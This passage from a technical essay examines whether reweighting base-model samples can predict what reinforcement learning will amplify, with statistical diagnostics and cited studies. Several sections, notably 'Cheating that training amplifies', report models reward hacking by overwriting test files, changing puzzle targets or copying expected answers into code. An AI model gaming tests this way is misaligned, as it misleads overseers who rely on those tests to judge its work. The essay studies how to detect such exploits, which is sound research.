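The ideal policy cheats almost every time, but a pool of 1,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of containing one that cheats. In the other 99% of pools, every reward is 0, so all the weights are equal and the preview predicts no change. The prediction also looks precise, with a standard error of zero and an effective sample size of 1,000.

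### What an empty sample rules out

If a behaviour has base rate a, then n independent outputs all miss it with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for a gives the highest base rate that zero sightings leave open at 95% confidence. *The Invisible Leash* states the exact limit, which is close to 3/n:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A behaviour that appears in none of 10,000 sampled outputs could still have a base rate of about 3 in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a behaviour with reward 1 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the behaviour could make up as much as 87% of the tilted distribution.

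The same reasoning gives the tilt at which an empty sample stops being informative. If the behaviour scores Δ more than everything else, tilting multiplies its odds by exp(tΔ). The odds start at no more than about 3/n, so they can reach 1 to 1 when exp(tΔ) = n/3, which means

t ≈ ln(n/3) / Δ

Above this tilt, a behaviour that never appeared in the pool could make up most of the ideal policy's outputs. The table gives the thresholds for a reward gap of 1.

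| Outputs with no sighting | Highest base rate left open | Tilt at which the share could be 1% | Tilt at which it could be 50% | Tilt at which it could be 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 8.1 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

Sampling ten times as many outputs raises each threshold by only 2.3. At t = 20, keeping the possible share below 50% would take about 1.5 billion outputs. These figures are worst cases, though. Most behaviours missing from 10,000 outputs are probably far rarer than 3 in 10,000, but we can't tell from the pool which ones are close to that limit.

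When the other outputs have varied rewards, the behaviour's share of the tilted distribution depends on their average weight, Z, which is estimated from the pool. A behaviour with reward r could take half of the distribution when t × r − log Z = ln(n/3). Suppose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an unseen exploit scores six standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 outputs, the exploit could take half of the tilted distribution at a tilt of only 1.55.

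If the outputs come from 100 prompts, with 100 outputs each, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to the average base rate over those prompts. The average tilted share is still at most 87%. This is because the tilted share rises more and more slowly as the base rate increases, so for a given average base rate, the average tilted share is highest when all the prompts have the same rate. These limits don't cover other prompts, which could have any base rate.

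All of this assumes that someone would recognise the behaviour if it appeared. An exploit that a classifier fails to label is counted as absent from the pool, however often the model produces it.

### How training finds rare outputs

Training draws far more outputs than a preview does. A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 outputs per prompt, generates and scores 2,048,000 outputs. Even if the test-overwriting trick stayed at its base rate throughout, the run would produce it about 20 times.

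*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes runs with the same total of 2,048,000 rollouts, from 1,000 updates with 256 prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compares exposure to loopholes before training with later exploitation. Its runs draw only 76,800 rollouts, in which the trick would appear 0.8 times on average.

The next table compares a pool of 1,000 with the two-million-rollout run, assuming the trick is possible on every prompt and stays at its base rate.

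| Base rate | Chance that the pool contains the trick | Expected sightings in training | Share of the tilted distribution, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,048 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 20 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.2 | 98% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.002 | 33% |

If the trick has a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it will nearly always be absent from the pool but nearly always turn up during the training run. At 1 in 10 million, the run would probably never produce the trick, even though the true tilted distribution still cheats 98% of the time. So at strong tilts, the true tilted distribution can overstate what training will find, while the pool's estimate understates it.

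Training also strongly reinforces a rare success when one occurs. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so one success among 16 rollouts gets a normalised score of √15, or about 3.9, while a success in a group where half succeed gets 1.

Training also draws each batch from the current policy, so rare outputs can become common in stages. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs open the test file, and 0.1% of those go on to overwrite it. If honest solutions also earn reward, and reading the tests helps the model write them, training may raise the share of outputs that open the file to 50% before it has rewarded a single overwrite. Overwrites would then make up 1 in 2,000 outputs, or about one per step of 2,048 rollouts, compared with one every 49 steps at the start. If each later step multiplied the odds of an overwrite by 1.1, overwrites would reach half of all outputs in another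 80 steps. Deng and colleagues say more generally that a policy that seldom cheats at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems it had failed in every sampled attempt. A pass/fail reward gave the model nothing to learn from, so the researchers first rewarded the fraction of tests passed. The rate of full solutions was still below 1% after this warm-up, and it stayed there for about 450 steps after they switched to the pass/fail reward, then jumped. By the end, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, had risen by nearly 100 percentage points. An estimate from the original model's samples would have predicted no full solutions under either reward.

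Training can also carry a behaviour from one prompt to another, because all prompts share the network's parameters. A preview misses this because it reweights each prompt's outputs separately. Suppose the trick appears in 10% of outputs on one prompt in a hundred, and never on the rest. At t = 20 the preview predicts cheating in nearly all outputs on that prompt, or about 1% of outputs overall. If the model learns a general habit of editing tests, the true overall rate could be close to 100%.

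*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this kind of sharing in a controlled setting where an agent has to switch to a new action after its own failures. The agent met many different rules, and a success on any of them strengthened the same switching mechanism. Whether training discovered the new action depended on the expected number of groups in which that action succeeded at least once. Below a threshold, training only reinforced what the agent already preferred. For the test-overwriting trick, the expected number would be about 20 of the 128,000 groups in the two-million-rollout run. One can estimate this number before training, but the threshold isn't the same in every setting. The paper's fit worked for a left-out training recipe that lay between the fitted ones, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

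Training doesn't always find a rare exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on deliberately biased rewards, and in two settings the models never exploited the bias during a standard run. One reward favoured a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and the other favoured rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The paper suggests that both behaviours were too uncommon in those tasks for the model to discover, and that longer training might have found them, but it tested neither idea. In cases like these, a pool that lacks the behaviour would correctly predict that it won't emerge in a short training run.

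### How training loses rare outputs

The opposite error is also possible, because training can eliminate rewarded outputs that a preview shows as amplified. With a pass/fail reward, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which is at least one. *The Invisible Leash* points out that the ideal policy therefore cannot have a lower pass@k than the base model, for any k. If a trained model does have a lower pass@k, training has departed from the tilted distribution.

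In Zhou's explanation, training can lose a correct solution that the model rarely samples. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. At a success rate of 0.2%, the figure is 98%. Under GRPO, a group of failures provides no reward signal. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts keep changing the shared parameters and making the policy less varied. If this drift suppresses the rare solution before training has sampled and reinforced it often enough, the solution can disappear.

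A rare solution can also lose probability to a common one on the same prompt. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 10% of the time and by another 0.1% of the time. A strong tilt keeps their ratio at 100 to 1 and raises them to about 99% and 1%. If training happens to sample only the common method, it raises that method's probability, and the rare method's probability may well fall because probabilities sum to one.

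A KL penalty should prevent this, but trainers usually estimate it from the policy's own rollouts. Zhou notes that once the policy has stopped producing an output, a penalty estimated this way cannot directly restore it.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers have used pass@k to debate whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. If training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty, then tested it on 821 competition problems outside the training set.

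| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Five other algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@128, so a weak penalty did not preserve the rare solutions.

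The same pattern appears in the individual problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

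Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already lie within the base model's distribution. Their evidence is that the trained model's responses had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own responses. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. They checked only two problems, and a per-token average is a poor guide to how often a whole response would be sampled. If training raised the log-probability of a 5,000-token response by 30 nats, the change would be 0.006 nats per token, or about 0.6% in perplexity, but a pool would still need around e³⁰ outputs to contain many like it.

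These results are encouraging for a preview because a few hundred base samples contain a correct answer to most of the problems that training learns to solve. However, Yue and colleagues evaluated models at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, while their own training runs drew rollouts at a temperature of 1. Failing to find a solution with the evaluation sampler therefore does not limit how often the training sampler would produce it.

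*The Invisible Leash* repeated the comparison with many more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics question and 16,384 on some other tasks. It counted a question as solved if a model succeeded at least once. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the original and trained versions both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. The trained version solved 48 that the original did not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Losses exceeded gains for every model tested, and in the six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of those the trained model solved.

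Some of these gains and losses are sampling noise. A model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192, so two identical models would often disagree about such questions. But their gains and losses would roughly balance, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a split of 175 against 48.

The 48 gains do not prove that training went beyond the tilted distribution either. After 8,192 failures, the base success rate could still be 3.7 in 10,000, which a tilt of 10 would raise to 89%. Of the 48 questions, 39 came from outside mathematics, where many budgets were only 1,024 or 2,048 attempts. The losses are harder to reconcile with the ideal policy, since no positive tilt lowers a success rate.

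Yang (2026) objects in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that many reported crossovers are statistically weak, and that limits on response length can create or hide them. Evaluators count a response as wrong if it runs out of tokens before giving an answer, which lowers the score of whichever model writes longer responses. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its base model on the same 1,000 prompts. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of tokens in 31% of its responses and the trained model in 12%, and their pass@k curves did not cross. The curves crossed at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 was statistically significant. Among nine public models tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a significant crossing, and it was no longer significant after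 correction for multiple tests.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems with the 32,000-token limit. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts, and were about two points behind at 128. The two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss. So some models do lose rare solutions, but it isn't safe to assume this in a preview.

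Another of Yang's findings is a more direct problem for previews. The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. With a pass/fail reward, a given tilt assigns the same success rate to any two prompts with the same base rate, so no single value of t could have predicted both results. The pool already contained plenty of successes for both problems, and a larger pool would not have helped.

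In each 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss came from 33 problems (3%) that the base model had solved and the trained model never did. The trained model almost always finished its responses to these problems, and more than half the time it gave the same wrong answer. Yang tried to get correct answers to nine such problems by giving ProRL the start of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and did so 17% of the time when given 4,096, which was often nearly the whole solution.

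Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four versions of GRPO and tested it on 3,000 problems, drawing 4,096 attempts for the 700 hardest to see what happens at larger sampling budgets. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. The crossing was statistically significant for one of the four. A model trained to imitate reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

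The experiment also tested extrapolation from a smaller sample. A statistical model fitted to 256 attempts per problem located the GRPO crossings fairly well, but its predictions for 4,096 attempts had the wrong sign for one GRPO version and for the imitation-trained model. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are hard to tell apart with 256 attempts, since both usually produce no successes. With 4,096 attempts, the first rate gives a 98% chance of solving the problem and the second gives a 4% chance.

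Zhou also reports that GRPO lowers pass@256, and that the losses are in problems the base model rarely solves. These results add little independent support. The benchmark scores for the base model and one of the three GRPO runs are identical to those of Yue and colleagues, and the tables are inconsistent, with more lost problems among the rarely solved ones (654 on average) than among all problems (201).

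Models trained by other methods do solve problems that the base model failed. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of seven or eight billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. Across the five models, 538 test problems went unsolved in 256 attempts before training, and 226 of these became solvable afterwards. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

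Some of the 226 newly solved problems may be due to luck, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 40% chance of being solved in any fresh set of 256 attempts. But luck should also make some solved problems unsolved, and only 38 changed in that direction. The gain came partly from the teacher's solutions, not from reinforcement learning alone. Those solutions also change the distribution that reinforcement learning starts from, so previewing the later stage would require new samples from the fine-tuned model.

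Ordinary reinforcement learning had widely varying effects around the average. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12% to 37% on one 30-problem competition, but lowered a Llama model's from 74% to 55% on a set of 500 easier problems. A sample of 256 outputs per problem would have missed most of the Qwen model's gain, and a preview could not have predicted the Llama model's loss.

### Cheating that training amplifies

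The pass@k experiments concern correct answers, but the same question applies to exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit two files, one for its answer and one containing the test. Training rewards any output that passes the test, while the researchers separately check whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle.

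They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, though they had the same loophole available. The 3B model ended up cheating in about 60% of its outputs, usually by changing the target to a number it could reach.

They then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated at a rate close to zero, but under reinforcement learning several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate reached 96% when it always chose the most likely next token, and 85% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. When they removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, its cheating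 rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and its honest success rate rose to about 78%.

The same examples affected other models far less. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and the cheating rates of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a separate experiment, Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were cheats. The larger set contained nearly 190 cheats, so for this model the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

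As with the curriculum, a preview has to use samples from the fine-tuned model, because samples taken before fine-tuning would give little information about a habit that the fine-tuning data introduced. If the fine-tuned model cheated in one of every 1,000 outputs on average, a pool of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one example of cheating.

Even a pool that contained cheats would probably underestimate how much the model will cheat after training. Honest solutions and cheats both pass the test, so tilting leaves the ratio between them unchanged. On a puzzle where the model cheats 1% of the time and succeeds honestly 40% of the time, cheating cannot exceed 2.4% of the tilted distribution. It can approach 100% only on puzzles that the model almost never solves honestly. In training, some models switched from correct solutions to cheating, which a tilt that rewards both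 equally does not predict. For exploits like this, even one example in the pool is a more useful warning than the exploit's weighted share.

The cheating also spread, in a different form, to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles. On HumanEval, the model cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into its code, so labelling a pool only for edited test files would have missed it.

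## Which checks detect a failed estimate

A weighted estimate can fail because a few sampled outputs hold nearly all the weight, which is visible in the pool. It can also fail because the pool lacks an output that would dominate the tilted distribution, and there may be no sign of this. The table applies four checks to an example of each failure. The pool of ten is the flattery example at t = 3. The pool of 1,000 comes from the coding model that can overwrite its tests, and none of the outputs in the pool overwrites them.

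| Check | Pool of ten, one output dominates | Pool of 1,000, exploit missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 1.3 out of 10 | 1,000 out of 1,000 |
| Largest normalised weight | 86% | 0.1% |
| Entropy-based KL estimate | 1.69 nats, cap 2.30 | 0 nats, cap 6.91 |
| Standard error of the behaviour's share | 10 points | 0 points |

Every check except the standard error clearly detects a problem with the pool of ten. All four have perfect values for the exploit pool, even though its estimate is wrong by almost 100 percentage points.

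### Effective sample size

The required precision determines the minimum effective sample size (ESS). For a behaviour unrelated to the reward, the standard error is at most √(0.25/ESS), so keeping it below 5 percentage points takes an ESS of about 100. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) also gives a stricter version of the ESS, which is 1 divided by the largest normalised weight. This version never exceeds the usual ESS, and it is 1.2 for the pool of ten.

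The usual formula for effective sample size (ESS) is only an approximation, and Elvira and colleagues doubt that it is a reasonable one. A low ESS is still a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example in which the ESS does detect missing samples. The target is a standard normal distribution restricted to values above 5, and the samples come from the full normal distribution. Of ten million draws, about three land above 5 and the rest have zero weight, so the ESS is about 3. With only 1,000 draws, almost certainly none would land above 5, and the estimate would be zero divided by zero, which is an obvious failure. An exponential tilt gives every output some weight, so when the exploit is missing from the sample, the ordinary outputs share all the weight equally and the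 calculation runs normally.

### The empirical variance

Another common test computes the variance of the estimate from the pool and stops sampling once it is small enough. As before, ρ is an output's tilted probability divided by its base probability. If Z is known, the estimate of a share is the average of f × ρ, and the usual estimate of its variance is

v = (1/n²) Σ fᵢ² ρᵢ² − (estimated share)² / n

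Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test can pass even when the pool is far too small. For any tolerance ε, there is a pool size of at most ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³) at which v falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This pool size is the same for every base distribution, target and yes-or-no behaviour, even though the number of samples required can be arbitrarily large.

This is roughly because v can stay large as the pool grows only if each doubling brings in an output whose ρ is large compared with the new pool size. But ρ averages exactly 1 over the base model, so only a limited number of doublings can be likely to do this. Within a fixed number of doublings, the pool must therefore reach a size at which it probably contains no such output, and v is then small.

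For ε = 0.1 the guaranteed pool size is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem shows a problem only in principle. The practical evidence comes from examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis sample from a Binomial(100, 0.5) distribution, the number of heads in 100 fair coin flips, and reweight to Binomial(100, 0.7). This is the same problem as the agent with 100 choices, for which exp(KL) was about 3,700. They estimate the total probability, which is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small as the sample grows to a million draws, and it is a misleading guide to the actual error.

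In 55% of samples of 100 draws, no draw exceeds 62 heads. The estimates from those samples average 0.05, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.03, so the correct value of 1 is more than 25 standard deviations away.

A preview uses a self-normalised standard error instead of v. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalised versions have the same flaw but have not proved it. The exploit pool has a standard error of zero, which shows that the flaw can occur. A small standard error is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate.

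### The largest weight, averaged over pools

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest normalised weight in each pool over repeated pools of the same size, and accepting that size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The largest weight always lies between 0 and 1, so its average is easy to estimate, and computing it does not require the normalising constant Z.

The test works because one weight tends to dominate when the pool is much smaller than exp(KL). Let a be the value of ρ that one base output in n exceeds, so the largest ρ in the pool is about a. The ratios up to a sum to about n times the tilted probability that ρ is below a. When n is too small, a is far below the typical ρ under the tilted distribution, so this probability is a lower tail, and most of a lower tail usually lies near its edge. Most of the sum therefore comes from ratios close to a. The pool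 has only about one such ratio, so the largest weight is a sizeable fraction of the total.

In the binomial example, this average correctly showed that small samples were inadequate, and it changed smoothly with sample size while the estimated standard deviation fluctuated erratically. For Knuth's grid paths, the average was above 0.2 at 1,000 samples, started to become small near 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

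The threshold of 0.01 is hard to meet for language models. The largest of n weights is at least 1/n, so no pool of fewer than 100 outputs can meet it. With a pass/fail reward and a strong tilt, the largest weight is one divided by the number of outputs that pass, so the pool needs about 100 passing outputs.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that whenever an estimate is good, its largest weight is small on average, although their bound is too loose to use in practice. The converse is false. In their counterexample, the base distribution is uniform over N items, and the target gives the last item just over half of the probability and divides the rest equally among the others. A sample much larger than 1 but much smaller than N usually misses the last item, so its weights are all equal and the failed estimate passes the check.

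The exploit is a similar counterexample. Across all possible pools of 1,000, the average largest weight is 0.011, just above the threshold, but only because one pool in a hundred contains the exploit, which then gets all the weight. If the test is averaged over 20 pools, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the exploit, and the average is then 0.001. Repeating the test helps detect missing outputs only if one of the repeated pools contains them.

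### The shape of the upper tail

The largest weight is a single number and varies a lot between pools. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use more of the pool by fitting a curve to the largest weights. For a pool of n they take the top 0.2n or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer, which means the top 94 of 1,000. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, whose density above a starting point u is

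(1/σ) × [1 + k(w − u)/σ]^(−1/k − 1)

Here σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail. The variance of the weights is infinite if k is above 0.5, and the mean is infinite if k is above 1. The estimate of k, written k̂, is the diagnostic, and the pool fails if k̂ exceeds

min( 1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7 )

The limit on k̂ is 0.5 for 100 outputs, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,000 or more. Inverting the first expression gives a minimum pool size of 10^(1/(1 − k̂)), which is about 2,200 at k̂ = 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. These are rules of thumb based on a target error of about 10% and many simulations. For a pool of 16, the limit is 0.17 and the fit would use only three weights, so the check is of little use.

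When rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weights have a Pareto tail with k equal to the tilt t, so the check fails once t passes 0.7. With normal rewards and 1,000 outputs, k̂ should be roughly 0.3 at t = 1, 0.7 at t = 2 and 1.1 at t = 3, judging by the shape of the tail, so the check should start to fail at a tilt of about 2.

A maximum reward bounds the weights, which makes their true variance finite, but k̂ can still be high if the bound is far above any weight in the pool. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed approximation to a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were bounded in every case, but the bound at 1,024 dimensions was about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight, and k̂ rose past 0.7 as the number of dimensions increased. The same can happen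 with reward models, because their scores have a ceiling that samples rarely approach.

The check also indicates when a standard error is reliable. Vehtari points out in the software guide *Pareto-khat diagnostics* that the usual formula gives error bars that are too narrow when the true variance is infinite, because any finite sample has a finite variance. The 2024 paper replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which reduces their noise but adds some bias. In models of 105 protein levels in tumour samples, where the true errors could be computed, error bars from these smoothed weights were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 but not above it. Near 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, rather than the usual four times.

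The threshold has become standard in Bayesian statistics. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which evaluates fast approximations for regression models, uses it but adds that an approximation with a large k̂ may still be useful. For an unbounded feature such as response length, Vehtari and colleagues also compute k̂ for the feature multiplied by the weight, and use the higher of the two values.

Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one could construct a case where a heavy tail looks thin in a small sample, and cite the N-item counterexample. They call such cases artificial and report that they have never met one in their applications, except in very small samples. That record is reassuring for smooth reward scores, where moderately high rewards are some evidence of higher ones. It is much less reassuring for exploits, because a model either overwrites the test file or doesn't, and the rewards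 of its honest attempts provide no evidence of the jump in reward from overwriting it. The exploit pool has no tail to fit, because all the weights are equal.

### A KL estimate close to its cap

The entropy-based estimate D equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, so the gap between D and its maximum, log n, indicates how many outputs share the weight. If that gap is less than log 10, or 2.3 nats, the weights are as concentrated as if fewer than ten outputs shared them equally. This is a convenient warning sign when a preview already reports D.

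A high D also gives a rough lower limit on the required sample size. Phan and colleagues proved that the mean of D exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2, so exp(KL) must be more than half of exp(mean D). With 1,000 outputs and a mean D of 6.5 nats, exp(KL) is above 330. But D cannot exceed log n, so this limit cannot exceed n/2. D can therefore show that a pool is close to the threshold, but not that it is below it.

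Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimates of the KL divergence to fail in the same way as the empirical variance, because a check that depends on the accuracy of the weighted sample is unlikely to detect that the sample is inaccurate. In the exploit pool, the estimated divergence D is zero, while the true divergence is about 11.5 nats.

### Doubling or splitting the pool

Doubling the pool should change a sound estimate by about a standard error and leave n/ESS, which estimates the second-moment ratio M, roughly constant. If n/ESS keeps rising as the pool grows, the larger pools still contain outputs with substantial weight that the smaller ones missed.

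If an estimate barely changes when the pool of candidates is doubled once, that is only weak evidence that it is reliable. With a continuous reward, the highest-scoring output in the doubled pool comes from the new half only half of the time. In an earlier version of the Pareto paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) tracked 100 running estimates whose weights had infinite variance. Some estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, and the measured variance of the weights was much greater with 10,000 draws than with 100.

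Splitting an existing pool in half gives an estimate of the bias without drawing new samples. For a large pool of n candidates, the bias is proportional to 1/n, so each half has twice the bias of the whole. The whole-pool estimate minus the average of the two half-pool estimates is therefore about equal in size to the bias of the whole-pool estimate. In the two-outcome example, where the true rate is 69%, pools of ten average 49% and pools of five average 35%. The 14-point difference is large enough to show a serious shortfall, but it is less than the actual shortfall of 20 points because the pools are too small for the 1/n rule to be accurate.

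This check suits previews with many prompts and few outputs per prompt, because averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of the noise from the difference. But it is unlikely to reveal that a pool lacks the exploit, since both halves of the pool would lack it too, and doubling a pool of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that puts a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The check can detect missing outputs, but it requires a sample from the tilted distribution.

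Let Ẑ be the average unnormalised weight in a pool. Averaged over ordinary pools, log Ẑ is at most log Z, which is the downward bias described earlier. For the upper bound, replace one randomly chosen member of each pool with a draw from the tilted distribution. The probability of any particular pool under this procedure is its ordinary probability multiplied by the average of ρ over its members, which is Ẑ/Z. Write P for the distribution of ordinary pools and P* for that of the altered ones. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

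log Z − (average of log Ẑ over ordinary pools) = KL(P ‖ P*)

(average of log Ẑ over altered pools) − log Z = KL(P* ‖ P)

Neither divergence can be negative, so the two averages lie on either side of log Z. The gap between them is the sum of the divergences. It also bounds the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilted distribution, counted in both directions. A small gap therefore shows that the pool is large enough, which no check on base samples alone can show.

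The upper bound needs a sample from the target, as the exploit shows. Suppose two base models differ only in that the first overwrites the test file once in 100,000 outputs and the second never does. At t = 20, log Z is 8.5 for the first and 0 for the second, yet 99% of pools of 1,000 from the first model contain no overwrite and look just like pools from the second. An upper bound computed from the pool alone would have to allow for exploits missing from the pool, so it could not be tight for the second model.

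An output from the tilted distribution is nearly always an overwrite. Adding one such output to a pool of 1,000 candidates raises log Ẑ to 13.1, compared with an average of 0.13 over ordinary pools. This gap of 13 nats shows that the original pool is inadequate, and the reason is clear from reading the added output.

Exact samples are hard to get. Rejection sampling draws outputs from the base model and keeps each one with probability exp(t × [r − maximum reward]). This requires knowing the maximum reward and, for the exploit, takes about 100,000 draws per accepted output. Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small story-writing model, targeting stories that a classifier rated over 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the lower bound from base samples generally failed because no sampled story met that threshold.

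A draw from soft best-of-n cannot replace the exact sample in this check, because it can only come from candidates already in a base pool. Ten exact samples may also be too few, since a behaviour that makes up 5% of the tilted distribution has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten.

### Outputs from a policy that has already been trained

A model trained earlier from the same base, on the same or a similar reward, is a more practical source of missing outputs. The simplest test is to score some of its outputs with the reward and look for any that score higher than everything in the pool. Even one shows that the pool is missing a higher-reward output, and its log-probability under the base model indicates how rarely the base model would sample that exact text.

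These outputs come from the trained policy q, so each weight must be multiplied by p(y)/q(y) to correct for the different sampler. The average of the corrected weights is another unbiased estimate of Z, as long as q can produce everything the tilted distribution can. Suppose a trained policy overwrites the tests in 90% of its outputs and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. Each overwrite then has a corrected weight of about 5,400, and each other output has one of about 10. Ten outputs from this policy would usually give an estimate of log Z near 8.5, while the pool of 1,000 base outputs gives 0. A disagreement that large shows that the pool has missed something important.

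This calculation needs token probabilities from both models. For long responses, log(p/q) can vary by many nats, so a few outputs may dominate these weights too. If they do, the trained policy is still useful for finding examples, but not for estimating their share.

A behaviour that is absent from the trained policy may still be present in the tilted distribution, because training can drop outputs. Zhao and colleagues measured this for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that minimises KL(q ‖ pₜ). They used the opposite divergence, KL(pₜ ‖ q), which penalises dropped outputs. On a text-infilling task, it was 14.1 nats for PPO and 4.9 nats for a method trained to minimise it. On toxic stories the difference was much smaller, with 1.32 nats for PPO and 1.12 nats for the other method.

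### What to compute and report

The following procedure uses only the pool, apart from the last step.

1. Compute the estimate over a range of tilts. At each tilt, record the ESS, the largest normalised weight and D for every prompt, and show the worst prompts as well as the average. With a continuous reward and at least a few hundred outputs per prompt, add k̂.
2. Split each pool in half and compare the average of the half-pool estimates with the full estimate.
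3. Stop at the lowest tilt where k̂ passes its limit, the average largest weight passes 0.01, or the split changes the result by more than the error one can tolerate. Pools of fewer than 100 outputs always fail the largest-weight test, so for an average over many prompts the split is the more useful guide.
4. Beyond that tilt, present the number only as the rate under soft best-of-n for that pool size, which it estimates without bias.
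5. For each behaviour of concern that never appeared, calculate the tilt at which it could reach a share that matters, using the zero-sighting bound.
6. If a related trained policy exists, score a sample of its outputs and list any behaviour that the pool lacks.

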